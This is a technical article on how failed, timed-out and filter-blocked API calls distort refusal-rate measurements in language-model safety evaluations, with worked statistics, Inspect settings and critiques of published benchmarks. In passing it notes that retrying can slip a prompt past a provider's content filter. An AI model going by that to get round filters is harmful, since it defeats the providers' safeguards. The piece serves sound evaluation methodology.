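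If the chance of losing a call depends only on something in the log, such as the prompt's length, *R*/(*R* + *C*) can be wrong but the evaluator can correct it. The correction is to find the refusal rate within each group of similar calls, then weight each group by its share of scheduled calls. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula, which for refusals is

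$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_v P(\text{refusal} \mid v, \text{valid})\,P(v)$$

where *v* is the recorded fact. Suppose a model refuses short prompts 30% of the time and long prompts 10% of the time, and the evaluator schedules 500 calls for each kind. If 40% of the long-prompt calls fail, 800 valid responses remain, of which 180 are refusals, and *R*/(*R* + *C*) gives 22.5%. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct 20%.

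This works only if every group has some valid responses. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Claude models accepted at most 100 images per case, which cut their response rates to 65–66%, compared with 99–100% for Gemini models. Because the number of images is known, an evaluator could compare the models fairly on cases within the limit, but would have no Claude responses to weight for larger cases.

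### Timeouts that remove long answers

A time limit can remove more compliant answers than refusals, because refusals tend to be short and compliant answers long. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 20%, and 10% of its compliant answers time out while no refusals do. Out of 1,000 calls, the evaluator gets 200 refusals, 720 compliant answers and 80 nulls. The refusal rate among valid responses is 200/920, or 21.7%. Here *R*/(*R* + *C* + *M*) gives the correct 20%, but only because every lost call was a non-refusal. Treating nulls as refusals gives 28%.

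More generally, let *ρ* be the true refusal rate, *a* the share of refusals that are lost and *b* the share of other responses that are lost. The expected counts then satisfy

$$\frac{R}{C} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The left side is the odds of refusal among valid responses, and the first factor on the right is the true odds. If *a* and *b* are equal, the rate among valid responses is unbiased no matter how many calls fail. In the timeout example, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.278.

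The same time limit would turn a true refusal rate of 50% into 52.6%, and 95% into 95.5%. On harmful prompts, the second change would lower measured compliance from 5% to 4.5%, so the evaluation would miss about a tenth of the compliant responses.

Random network errors can also have this effect if the model is an agent that makes many calls in one run. *Propensity Inference* lists this among the patterns that would be concerning: every call is equally likely to fail, but the number of turns is related to the outcome. If each call has a 0.5% chance of ending the run, an agent that refuses on its first turn finishes its run 99.5% of the time, while one that takes 20 turns to carry out the request finishes only 90.5% of the time.

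You can't tell from the valid responses alone whether any of this has happened. The statisticians Jiang and Ding call the missing-at-random assumption untestable and warn that it can be too strong in practice. But logs and a few extra calls can provide clues. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which used several models to classify malicious-code prompts, recorded 131 errors from gpt-oss-120b. Harmless test prompts sent with the same key in the same period went through, so the service wasn't down. The errors came mainly from a content filter at the hosting provider, and 115 of the 123 blocked prompts belonged to a single collection of openly harmful requests.

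The test itself can also cause runs to be lost, depending on how the model behaves. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect company permissions. It excluded 174 of 6,768 runs on legitimate tasks because the agent asked the user to verify something and the test had no reply prepared. GPT 6 Luna lost 67 of its 564 runs this way and Claude Opus 5.5 lost one, so the exclusions fell mostly on models that asked more questions. Counting the excluded runs as incomplete lowered completion rates by 0.2 to 9.1 points, depending on the model.

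### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't know why calls failed can still limit how much they matter. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed how to do this for any outcome that has a known minimum and maximum. For refusals, start by splitting the rate over all scheduled calls into two parts:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{R}{R+C}\times\frac{R+C}{R+C+M} + q\times\frac{M}{R+C+M}$$

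Here *q* is the share of the lost calls that the model would have refused. It is the only unknown on the right, and it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives

$$\frac{R}{R+C+M} \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; \frac{R+M}{R+C+M}$$

The two formulas that keep nulls in the denominator therefore give the lower and upper ends of a range. The width of the range equals the share of calls that failed. For model B, the range is 9.2% to 17.2%, a width of 8 points.

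Manski's own example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men and found 64 of them again six months later, 21 of whom had homes. Leaving out the missing men gives a rate of 33%. The bounds are 20% (21 of 106) if none of the missing men had homes and 59% (63 of 106) if all of them did, a wide but still informative range. For women the bounds were 10% and 65%, so without some assumption about the missing people, researchers could not tell whether men or women were more likely to find homes.

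If two models' ranges don't overlap, the model with the higher range refuses more, whatever the null calls would have returned. With equal numbers of scheduled calls, this means that one model must have more refusals than the other has refusals and nulls combined. Model A's 10.0% lies inside model B's range, so we can't tell from these data which model refuses more. B's rate minus A's could be anywhere from −0.8 to +7.2 percentage points. A model with 250 refusals and 80 nulls would have a range of 25.0% to 33.0%, so it would clearly refuse more than either A or B.

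These bounds are often pessimistic, so the evaluator can also calculate how unusual the lost calls would have to be to change the conclusion. For model B's true rate to be three points above model A's, B would have had to refuse 38 of its 80 lost calls, or 48%, compared with 10% of the rest. That is very unlikely if a server outage caused the errors, but quite possible if they came mostly from the most harmful prompts.

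The evaluator could instead assume that the refusal rate among the lost calls was between 5% and 20%, which narrows model B's range to 9.6%–10.8%. But stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Bounds and confidence intervals address different errors. Ten times as many calls would shrink the confidence interval, but if 8% of them still failed, the bounds would stay 8 points apart. A cautious combined interval runs from the lower confidence limit of the lower bound to the upper confidence limit of the upper bound. For model B, this is about 7.4% to 19.5%, assuming independent calls.

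Even a few failed calls can matter when refusals are rare. In their study of cultural norms, Eriksson and colleagues recorded 195 refusals from GPT-5 in 82,935 calls, and another 84 calls returned no content. If all 84 were refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.34% instead of 0.24%. That difference had no practical effect on their main results, but it would be a large relative error in a study of how often GPT-5 refuses.

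### Pooling responses or averaging prompts

Suppose an evaluation has two prompts with five scheduled calls each. The model refuses the first prompt all five times. Four calls for the second prompt fail, and the fifth gets a compliant answer. Pooling the six valid responses gives a refusal rate of 83%. Averaging the two prompts' rates, 100% and 0%, gives 50%.

With *r<sub>i</sub>* refusals among *m<sub>i</sub>* valid responses to prompt *i*, the two rates are

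$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad \text{averaged by prompt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{m_i}$$

The pooled rate and the average of the per-prompt rates are identical when every prompt has the same number of valid responses. When the numbers differ, pooling gives more weight to the prompts that lost fewer calls, although the evaluator planned to weight them all equally. Averaging by prompt applies the correction from Manski's formula, using the prompt as the recorded fact. It removes the bias that arises when some prompts lose more calls than others, provided that within each prompt, whether a call is lost doesn't depend on the response.

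Averaging the per-prompt refusal rates can't remove the bias from timeouts that affect only long answers. It also gives a single surviving response as much weight as five responses to another prompt, which makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the 50% estimate depends on only one answer to the second prompt. The worst-case bounds are 50% and 90% whether we average by prompt or pool all responses, because every prompt had five scheduled calls.

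A prompt with no valid responses has no refusal rate, so an average that leaves it out applies only to the remaining prompts. Suppose six of 200 prompts have no valid responses, and the other 194 average 84%. The six missing rates could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 200 prompts is between 81.5% and 84.5%, even if the 194 measured rates are taken as exact.

Such prompts also suggest that the losses weren't random. If each call had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all five calls for a prompt would be about one in three million. A prompt that loses all five probably exceeded a length limit, triggered a filter or ran during an outage, which the timestamps should help to identify.

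Uneven losses can distort comparisons between models in the same way. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), which gave AI agents faulty tool results, excluded 84 of 480 runs, mostly because they hit a step limit. Thirty-seven of these came from the condition where the tool returned an unrecognised error code, which tended to send Llama models into retry loops. None of the excluded runs came from GPT models. According to the paper, this does not confound the comparison between models, because the exclusions clustered in only one group of them.

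That argument doesn't hold for overall averages, which cover a different mix of conditions for Llama than for GPT. Comparing the models within each condition would solve that problem, but the results would still leave out one kind of behaviour, because the excluded loops were themselves responses to the faulty tool.

### What retries can and can't repair

After a transport failure, the evaluator can send the prompt again to restore the planned number of responses. This is the best remedy for an outage. Zhao and Lin, for example, repeated every run that ended in an infrastructure error and scored only the completed ones.

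Retrying doesn't help when the failure depends on the answer. In the timeout example, each retry has the same chance of each outcome as the original call, so retrying until every call succeeds produces 1,000 valid responses with about 217 refusals. The rate is still 21.7%, but coverage is now 100%, and the nulls that might have alerted a reader are gone. The retries replaced only long answers, never refusals. The evaluator needs a longer time limit, at least for the calls that timed out. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) replaced four failed trials and raised the limit from 60 to 180 seconds for two of the replacements.

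Retrying a call because of what the response contains is worse. The same study retried requests that returned unparseable output. That is understandable when the task is to produce a number, but in a refusal evaluation it can discard the refusals you are trying to count. If a script makes up to three attempts and keeps the first response that isn't a refusal, a prompt with a 50% refusal probability will be recorded as a refusal only 12.5% of the time.

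Blocks by a provider's filter can also go missing from the record. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a paper about a guessing game built on encyclopedia text, found that Moonshot's filter let two requests through, then blocked ten identical requests in a row that used the same prompt. A script that retries every error would eventually get an answer through a filter like this and record no block. The evaluator should therefore retry only transport failures and keep a record of every attempt.

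### Is a provider block a refusal?

Blocks are harder to classify than timeouts because they are deliberate. The case for counting them as refusals is strongest in a test of the deployed service. *BioDisclose* (2026) tested whether five commercial systems reveal hazardous biomedical details. It gives every blocked request its safest score because the test covers the complete system, including the provider's filters, and a blocked user learns nothing. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) also records a block by Microsoft's Azure filter as a refusal, but flags it separately.

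Anyone who takes this position has to apply it to harmless requests as well, as Zhao and Lin do. They count a block on a forbidden task as a safe stop, unless the agent had already done harm, and a block on a legitimate one as an incomplete task. A provider therefore can't improve its overall results by blocking everything.

One argument against counting blocked calls as refusals is that an input filter acts before the model has produced anything. In *EnigmaForge*, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, which included some of the hardest problems in the set, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A refusal rate of 97.5% would be accurate for the filter but give almost no information about the model. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether language models used as graders change their verdicts when the instructions change, excludes provider stops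 for a similar reason. If it counted a stop as a verdict, a grader that stopped every time would appear perfectly consistent.

The filter may belong to someone other than the model's developer. In *Code as a Weapon*, it belonged to a company hosting an open model, so another host might have let the same prompts through. Filters can also change while the model stays the same, which could make the refusal rate jump between two runs of the same evaluation.

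Neither argument shows that leaving out the blocked calls gives the model's own refusal rate. For estimating that rate, the blocked calls are missing data, and whether a call is missing depends heavily on its content. Suppose that, out of 1,000 calls, a filter blocks 300, and the model refuses 560 and complies with 140. The service withheld an answer 86% of the time. The model refused 80% of the calls that reached it, but those were only the prompts that passed the filter. Its refusal rate on all 1,000 calls could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. If the blocked prompts were the most blatant ones, the model might well have refused most of them, but confirming that would require access without the filter. *BioDisclose* includes a second analysis without the blocked requests, which is a useful check but describes only the requests that got through.

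Output filters further weaken the case for counting blocked calls as refusals, because a block may mean that the model had begun to comply. Counting it as a refusal would then record the opposite of what the model did. If the log contains a fragment of the response, the evaluator can at least read it.

Evaluators need to distinguish blocked requests from ordinary errors in their logs, however they count the blocks. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, defines a system-level refusal as a blocked request that returns an error message or no output. Without further checks, a server fault would fit that description. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) instead identifies blocks by the specific message or stop reason that each provider uses, and keeps these "API refusals" separate from refusals by the model.

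## How evaluation software and model interfaces record failures

Evaluation software needs a rule for every blocked, failed or ungraded call, and it uses a default if the evaluator doesn't choose one. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect has detailed public rules for these cases. They may change between versions, and Inspect had reached version 0.3.287 by 31 October 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026).

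Inspect's usual scores measure capability, so a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including no answer, scores 0. That works for a maths test, but in a refusal test, counting a missing answer as 0 can raise or lower the refusal rate.

In Inspect, a "sample" is one item in the dataset, here one prompt. An "epoch" is one pass through the whole dataset, so five epochs give five responses per prompt.

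### Verdicts, errors and unscored responses

In Inspect, a scorer turns each response into a score. If the scorer returns a verdict, the score counts in the denominator. If scoring fails with an error, Inspect saves the error and no score. The scorer can also mark a response as unscored, for example because the grader model's verdict was unreadable. Inspect then stores the score as NaN ("not a number") and leaves it out of the metrics.

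UK AISI illustrates this with four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. The accuracy is 1/2. The summary lists two scored samples and one unscored sample, but the scoring error appears only in that sample's record. The two counts therefore add up to three, although the run had four samples.

Suppose the third sample had failed earlier, while the model was still working on the task. With the `score_on_error` option, Inspect runs the scorer on whatever work exists at that point. If the scorer marks that work incorrect, the sample is counted in the denominator and accuracy falls to 1/3.

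Inspect uses the label INCORRECT for a wrong or unusable answer and NOANSWER for an empty response or a refusal that the scorer has detected. Both become 0 by default and stay in the denominator. The default averaging converts NOANSWER to 0 before Inspect calculates most metrics, so the two labels affect those metrics identically.

A scorer can also attach a reason code. The standard codes include "refusal", "no_response" and "grader_failed", but none is specific to provider blocks, so an evaluator who wants to track them has to add a custom code.

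According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default continues the sample after a provider block, with the stop reason "content_filter", rather than treating the block as an error. It then scores whatever the model produced. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task.

### Options that change the denominator

| Option | Default | Effect |
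| --- | --- | --- |
| `fail_on_error` | Stop the run at the first error | A tolerance lets the run continue, and errored samples drop out of the denominator |
| `retry_on_error` | Off | Reruns an errored sample up to a chosen number of times |
| `score_on_error` | Off | Scores whatever exists after the last attempt fails, so the sample can stay in the denominator |
| `fail_on_refusal` | Off | Turns a provider block into an error |
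| `retry_refusals` | Depends on the agent | Repeats a blocked request within an agent's run |

Stopping at the first error is inconvenient, but it prevents an incomplete run from being mistaken for a complete one. Inspect keeps the finished samples, and the evaluator can resume the run. The evaluator can also set how many errors to tolerate, as a share or a count of samples. With `fail_on_error=0.1`, up to 10% of samples can end in errors, which would make the worst-case range for the refusal rate up to 10 points wide.

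The name `fail_on_refusal` is misleading because the option responds only to the "content_filter" stop reason. A model that declines in ordinary text doesn't trigger it. The option also stops the whole run at the first block unless the evaluator sets a tolerance. With a tolerance set, blocks count towards the same limit as transport failures, so a run with a 10% tolerance would fail if the provider blocked 11% of the prompts.

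Setting `fail_on_refusal` for the whole evaluation also applies it to grader models. If a grader's provider then blocked a harmful response, the entire sample would end in an error, even though the tested model had answered. UK AISI shows how to exempt the grader.

An Inspect log with the status "success" can still contain errors. Inspect assigns that status if the evaluator tolerates all errors, whether or not it scores the errored samples. After a crash, if some agent runs keep hanging, the evaluator can also tell Inspect to record them as errors and close the log as a success. The `--incomplete-max` option limits how many unfinished samples Inspect can close this way, so that a provider outage doesn't go unnoticed.

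### Retries

UK AISI warns that retries can shift the distribution of results. For example, if only certain kinds of input trigger a bug, those inputs get more attempts than the others and may therefore be more likely to succeed. UK AISI advises checking afterwards whether retried samples have significantly different results, and Inspect saves the original errors to make this possible.

A difference in refusal rate between retried and other samples doesn't prove that the retries caused it, because the prompts whose calls failed may have been more or less likely to be refused from the start. With several responses per prompt, the evaluator can better compare retried and first-attempt responses to the same prompt.

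Retrying blocked requests can change a refusal rate substantially. Inspect's `react()` agent doesn't retry a blocked request by default, while its `deepagent()` agent retries it three times. If a provider blocks a request half the time, independently on each attempt, `react()` ends with a block in 50% of runs and `deepagent()` in 6.25%. An evaluator could mistake this for a difference between models. Combining `fail_on_refusal` with three retries on error has the same effect as `deepagent()`'s retries.

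Grader failures can also lead to new responses from the tested model. If the grader's API call fails with an error, `retry_on_error` can rerun the whole sample, including the call to the tested model. If the grader fails more often on harmful answers than on refusals, harmful answers are replaced more often, and the new responses may be refusals, which raises the measured refusal rate. Grading the saved response again is safer. An unreadable verdict doesn't cause this problem, because Inspect treats it as a completed scoring attempt and doesn't retry the sample.

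### Coding refusal as 1 or as 0

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts once each. The model refuses 60 and complies with 20. The provider blocks 10 before the model writes anything, and the scorer labels these empty responses NOANSWER. Another 6 calls fail in transport, and the grader gives unreadable verdicts on the last 4.

The evaluator could score refusals as 1 and read the refusal rate directly, or score compliance as 1 and subtract the compliance rate from 100%. The two methods give different refusal rates under some settings.

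| Settings | Responses in the denominator | Refusal scored as 1 | Compliance scored as 1, then subtracted from 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerate errors | 90 | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Tolerate errors and score them as NOANSWER | 96 | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Tolerate errors and treat blocks as errors | 80 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

In the first row, each of the ten blocks scores 0. Those zeros count as non-refusals if 1 means refusal, but as refusals if 1 means compliance and the refusal rate is calculated by subtraction. The same responses therefore produce reported rates 11 points apart. Scoring the six transport failures as 0 too widens the gap to nearly 17 points.

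The third row excludes the blocks and transport failures, and the methods agree on the refusal rate among responses that the model wrote and the grader could judge. This rate may differ from the model's refusal rate on all 100 prompts, as the previous section explained.

The example assumes that the scorer recognises an empty response. A grader model might instead classify it as a refusal or as harmless, or return something unreadable. The evaluator can avoid this by writing a scorer that checks the stop reason before it calls the grader, then returns a category such as "refusal", "compliance" or "provider block" instead of a number.

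Inspect's `frequency()` metric gives the share or count of each category. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a related function, `categorical()`, also lists categories with no cases. Both cover only scored responses, so the evaluator has to count transport failures and unreadable verdicts separately.

### How lost repeats disappear from the summary

When an evaluation has several epochs, Inspect normally combines each prompt's scores into one before it calculates the metrics. By default, it takes the mean of the scores that exist. In UK AISI's example, a prompt with one correct response and one unscored response gets a combined score of 1.0, and the summary counts one scored sample and no unscored ones.

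This can hide large losses. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 prompts five times each, and the grader's verdict is unreadable for a random fifth of the responses. About 200 of the 1,000 verdicts are missing, but a prompt has no score only if all five of its verdicts are missing, which has a probability of 0.032%. The summary therefore has a 94% chance of showing 200 scored samples and none unscored. The unscored count also omits responses lost to errors. The evaluator can still calculate coverage from the individual records.

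The default mean is equivalent to averaging by prompt, while `frequency()` uses every scored response and so gives the pooled rate. If the four missing responses in the previous section's two-prompt example were unscored, Inspect's default accuracy metric would give a refusal rate of 50% with refusals scored as 1, and `frequency()` would give 83%.

An evaluator who turns off the averaging to keep the repeats visible also has to tell Inspect to cluster the standard error by prompt.

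The `majority` option combines a prompt's scores by taking the score that more than half of the responses share, and marks the prompt as unscored if there is none. With two responses per prompt, it drops every prompt with a mixed result. In the refusal example from the statistics section, that would remove about 17 of the 200 prompts and raise the expected refusal rate from 83.6% to 86.7%. The summary would also show about 17 unscored samples, even though every response had a verdict.

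For an any-of-*K* rate, Inspect has `pass_at_k`, which estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* responses. To measure harmful answers this way, the evaluator has to count compliance as success. If refusals are coded as 1 instead, the evaluator would subtract `pass_k_k`, the chance that all *k* responses succeed, from 100%. Blocks that score 0 distort this result too, because a prompt with four refusals and one block would be counted as if the model had complied once.

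### What the provider sends back

Inspect can apply its rules only to what the provider's interface reports. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and *Claude API errors*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and *Error codes*, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

| Signal | Provider | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop reason "refusal", HTTP code 200 | Anthropic | Provider block |
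| Normal stop reason but no content | Anthropic | Empty response |
| Code 400 | Anthropic | Rejected input, faulty request or spending limit |
| Incomplete response with reason "content_filter" | OpenAI | Provider block |
| Error `cyber_policy` | OpenAI | Blocked request or suspended access |
| Error `invalid_prompt` | OpenAI | Possibly a usage-policy block |
| A block reason and no response | Google | Block on the prompt |
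| A finish reason but no content | Google | Block on the response |
| Code 429 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Rate limit or spending limit |
| Codes 500, 503, 504 or 529 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Server error, timeout or overload |

### Blocks that look like successful calls

A block by an Anthropic classifier returns HTTP code 200, and Anthropic warns that in a batch it also has the status "succeeded". The block usually has a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but the category can be empty, so a script should identify blocks by the stop reason.

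The categories can reveal blocks unrelated to the harmfulness of a request. One of them, "reasoning_extraction", covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering and a reasoning field in structured output. Evaluation templates often include these features. An evaluator who adds such a template to harmless prompts could measure a high rate of over-refusal caused by the template.

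Claude can also return an empty response with a normal stop reason, typically after using a tool. Anthropic attributes this to the model treating its turn as finished. The empty response is neither a block nor a transport failure, and a script that counts all empty responses as refusals would misclassify it.

Google's interface returns the model's responses in a list of "candidates". When a filter blocks the prompt, there are no candidates and a separate field holds the reason. When a filter blocks the response, Google Cloud documents a candidate with a finish reason but no content. Blocked requests return HTTP code 200, according to a reply on Google's developer forum (*FinishReason*). A script that reads the first candidate without checking that it exists would typically raise an exception on a blocked prompt. If the script catches the exception and logs an error, the block is recorded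 with the transport failures.

Google's block reason OTHER is a catch-all, and Google Cloud notes beside it that the interface doesn't support every language. In a multilingual evaluation, a block with this reason may therefore result from the request's language rather than its content.

### Blocks that look like errors

OpenAI has a separate content type for refusals by the model, which makes some of them easy to find. Blocks are harder to distinguish from other failures. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists the possible codes in a response's error field, which include "server_error" and "rate_limit_exceeded" as well as "invalid_prompt" and "image_content_policy_violation". A script that checks only whether this field is empty couldn't tell transport failures from blocks.

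The error type may not show that a call failed because of a policy block. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a user posted the full error for a prompt that OpenAI had flagged under its usage policy. The type was "invalid_request_error", which sounds like a mistake in the user's program. Only the error code, "invalid_prompt", and the message pointed to a policy block.

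Anthropic's code 400 is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the request was refused at the validation check, that it was malformed, or that the account had reached its spending limit. Claude Opus 5.5 also returns this code if a script tries to turn off the model's thinking, as some older scripts do. An evaluator who ran such a script and counted every 400 as a refusal would report a refusal rate of 100%, even though no prompt had reached the model. Reading the error message, or sending one harmless prompt first, would catch the mistake.

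Some blocks affect more than one prompt. If OpenAI's systems detect enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may temporarily suspend an organisation's access to the model, and further requests return the error `cyber_policy`. A test that sends harmful prompts first could therefore cause its later, harmless prompts to fail. Counting those failures as refusals would make the model look over-cautious. Sending the harmless prompts first can help prevent this, and many identical errors in a row may indicate a suspension.

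Spending limits can create a similar pattern. They return the same error code as ordinary rate limits, 429, but OpenAI notes that retrying doesn't restore access until someone changes the limit or adds credit. Once the limit is reached, the rest of the run is lost. If the script sends prompts one category at a time, entire categories can go missing, and shuffling the prompts beforehand helps prevent this.

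Safety checks can cause timeouts. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that extra checks can slow a response, and that OpenAI may withhold the content afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a streaming case in which no text appears if the check fails. An evaluator with a short time limit may therefore log a disproportionate number of timeouts on sensitive prompts, and can't treat them as random network faults.

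The provider's client software can hide failures from the evaluator's script. Anthropic's official client retries connection errors, rate limits and server errors twice by default, so a single log entry may represent up to three requests. In streaming mode, an error can arrive after the initial 200 status code, so the script also needs to check how the stream ended.

### Answers from a different model

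A block may not appear in the results if another model answers the prompt. Anthropic lets developers choose a fallback model for requests that its classifiers block, and Inspect supports this through its `fallback_models` option. The setting is useful in a product but unsuitable for measuring one model's refusals, because the grader would score the other model's response. Both Anthropic and Inspect record which model answered, so an evaluator can find these cases afterwards.

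Fallbacks also make the result depend on traffic, because Anthropic returns the original refusal if the fallback model has reached its rate limit. The same prompts could therefore produce more refusals on a busy day, even if the classifier made identical decisions.

After a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic can send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. It recognises the conversation from a hash of its earlier content. Repeats of an identical prompt might match that hash, so one block could send several of the remaining repeats to the fallback model. Leaving fallbacks off avoids this problem.

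Similar switches can happen without the evaluator asking for them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how automated monitors for Codex, its coding product, send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. An evaluator testing through such a product needs to confirm which model produced each response.

### Two other tools

The AI software company DataRobot has a refusal benchmark for agents in which a judge model scores safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* notes that a content filter can reject some adversarial prompts with code 400 when the judge is called. The benchmark marks these cases as inconclusive instead of scoring them 0. By default, Inspect stops the run if an API error reaches the scorer.

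DataRobot, though, counts a response as safe if the agent refused, deflected or answered harmlessly, so its score is not a refusal rate. An agent that rarely refuses could score 95%. The inconclusive cases also probably include some of the most harmful material.

Pydantic AI is a framework for building agents, but some evaluators may use it to send their prompts. Like Inspect, it has an optional setting that treats every response with the finish reason "content_filter" as an error. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* specifies that this applies even if the provider returned partial text or a refusal in words. In its example, the text is a plain statement that the model can't help. With the setting on, a script that drops errors would lose that refusal unless it catches this type of error separately and saves the text.

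## How published studies counted failed and blocked calls

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse biological research prompts. Its 141 prompts come in groups of three that share a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but have increasingly dangerous targets. In the benign tier, the target is a human protein. In the borderline tier, it comes from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use tier, it is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026, the researchers collected five responses to each prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7.

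That plan required 13,395 calls. Six timed out, and Weidener and colleagues dropped them, leaving 13,389. They describe the losses as non-systematic and spread over three models and two prompts, but their totals by tier imply four losses among the benign prompts and one in each of the other tiers, so the timeouts must have affected at least three prompts. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because even if all six timeouts had come from the same model, its overall refusal rate could have changed by less than one percentage point.

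The rule for provider blocks affects the results much more. When a provider's filter blocked a call, the researchers recorded a direct refusal with the reason "safety policy" and skipped the grading. Three judge models labeled every other response as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (a deflection or an answer to a narrower question), direct refusal, or non-responsive (off-topic, truncated or empty for reasons other than safety). The researchers used the most common label, or the most restrictive of the three if all the judges disagreed.

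### Three definitions of strict refusal

The paper's main result is a "strict refusal" rate, which it defines in three ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive outputs, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. A supplement counts all three labels and presents this as the main study's definition. The table applies each definition to the paper's breakdown of labels for dual-use prompts.

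| Model | Direct + non-responsive | Direct + indirect | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.0% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

The definition of refusal makes no difference for Claude Opus 4.7, but it changes the order of Gemini and MiniMax. The published rates for individual models count direct and indirect refusals. The totals by tier seem to count direct refusals and non-responsive outputs, since the dual-use total is 41.8%, while the individual rates for the same 18 models average 42.4%.

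One of the paper's conclusions about DeepSeek R1 depends on this choice. The results for individual models give R1's refusal rate on benign calls as 0.4% (1 response out of 235), while the supplement gives 11.9% (28 responses). Weidener and colleagues also report that R1's refusals are concentrated in prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts (*p* ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>), and conclude that R1 follows a different refusal logic from Claude. One refusal can't produce a *p*-value that small. The finding almost certainly depends on non-responsive outputs, which by the paper's own definition have nothing to do with safety policy. R1 may simply have had trouble giving usable answers to those prompts.

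A separate control test introduced another inconsistency by counting empty replies as refusals, whereas the main study would normally count them as non-responsive. The control test used 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and a phrase-matching program classified the replies. The program counted 11 refusals in R1's 75 control calls. In the 235 dual-use calls, R1 had no refusals and 11 non-responsive outputs, so some of its control refusals may have been empty replies.

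The researchers flagged 257 responses, about 2% of those the main panel judged, because all three judges had chosen different labels. In all but one case, the final label was direct refusal, indirect refusal or non-responsive. They argue that this leaves the refusal rate unaffected, which is true only if all three labels count as refusals. Under either of the narrower definitions, the choice of label can decide whether the response counts as a refusal.

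### Five responses and one label per prompt

Weidener and colleagues report most rates as shares of individual responses, but for some analyses they give each prompt the most common label among its five responses. As with Larsen's majority labels, this can give a different refusal rate from averaging the responses.

With five possible labels, the most common one may not have a majority. For example, a prompt with two compliant responses, one direct refusal, one indirect refusal and one non-responsive output would get the label "compliance".

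For Claude, the two methods gave almost the same result. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 112 of 703 matched responses changed to refusals and one changed the other way, a net rise of 15.8 percentage points in the refusal rate. When each prompt was counted once, by its most common label, 23 of the 141 prompts changed to refusals and none changed back, a rise of 16.3 points.

The methods agree because Claude's outcomes barely varied between repeats. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had different outcomes in only six of the 703 matched pairs. This puts a limit on the within-prompt variance. If the two models refuse a prompt with probabilities *p* and *q*, independent responses will disagree with probability

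$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = p(1-p)+q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the two models' within-prompt variances for that prompt, so their sum can't exceed the chance of disagreement. Six disagreements in 703 pairs therefore suggest an average *W* of at most about 0.004. Both models refused 75% of the time, so *V* + *W* is about 0.19. The intraclass correlation is then at least about 0.98, which means the second to fifth responses from these models added almost no information.

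The paper's confidence intervals treat all the responses as independent. Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign prompts is 76.6%, with an interval of 70.8% to 81.6% based on 235 responses. If the five responses to each prompt are near-copies, there are effectively only 47 observations, and the Wilson interval for similar prompts widens to about 63% to 86%. The increase from 33.3% for Opus 4.6 is still clear, because the most common label changed to a refusal on 21 of the 47 benign prompts and changed the other way on none.

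### A grader that rejected full answers

In a side study, Weidener and colleagues tested whether the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request) affected refusals. They sent 36 of the prompts to five models under four alternative system prompts, again with five responses each, for 3,600 calls. Two of the original judges were unavailable, so the team replaced them.

One replacement judge, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, marked 1,335 of 2,298 judged responses (58.1%) as non-responsive. The other two judges marked 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses that way. When the researchers read the affected responses, they found long technical answers.

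The tie-breaking rule made this worse. When the three judges all gave different labels, the final label was the most restrictive one. One faulty verdict of non-responsive could therefore override a judge who chose compliance and another who chose partial compliance, even though both agreed that the model had helped.

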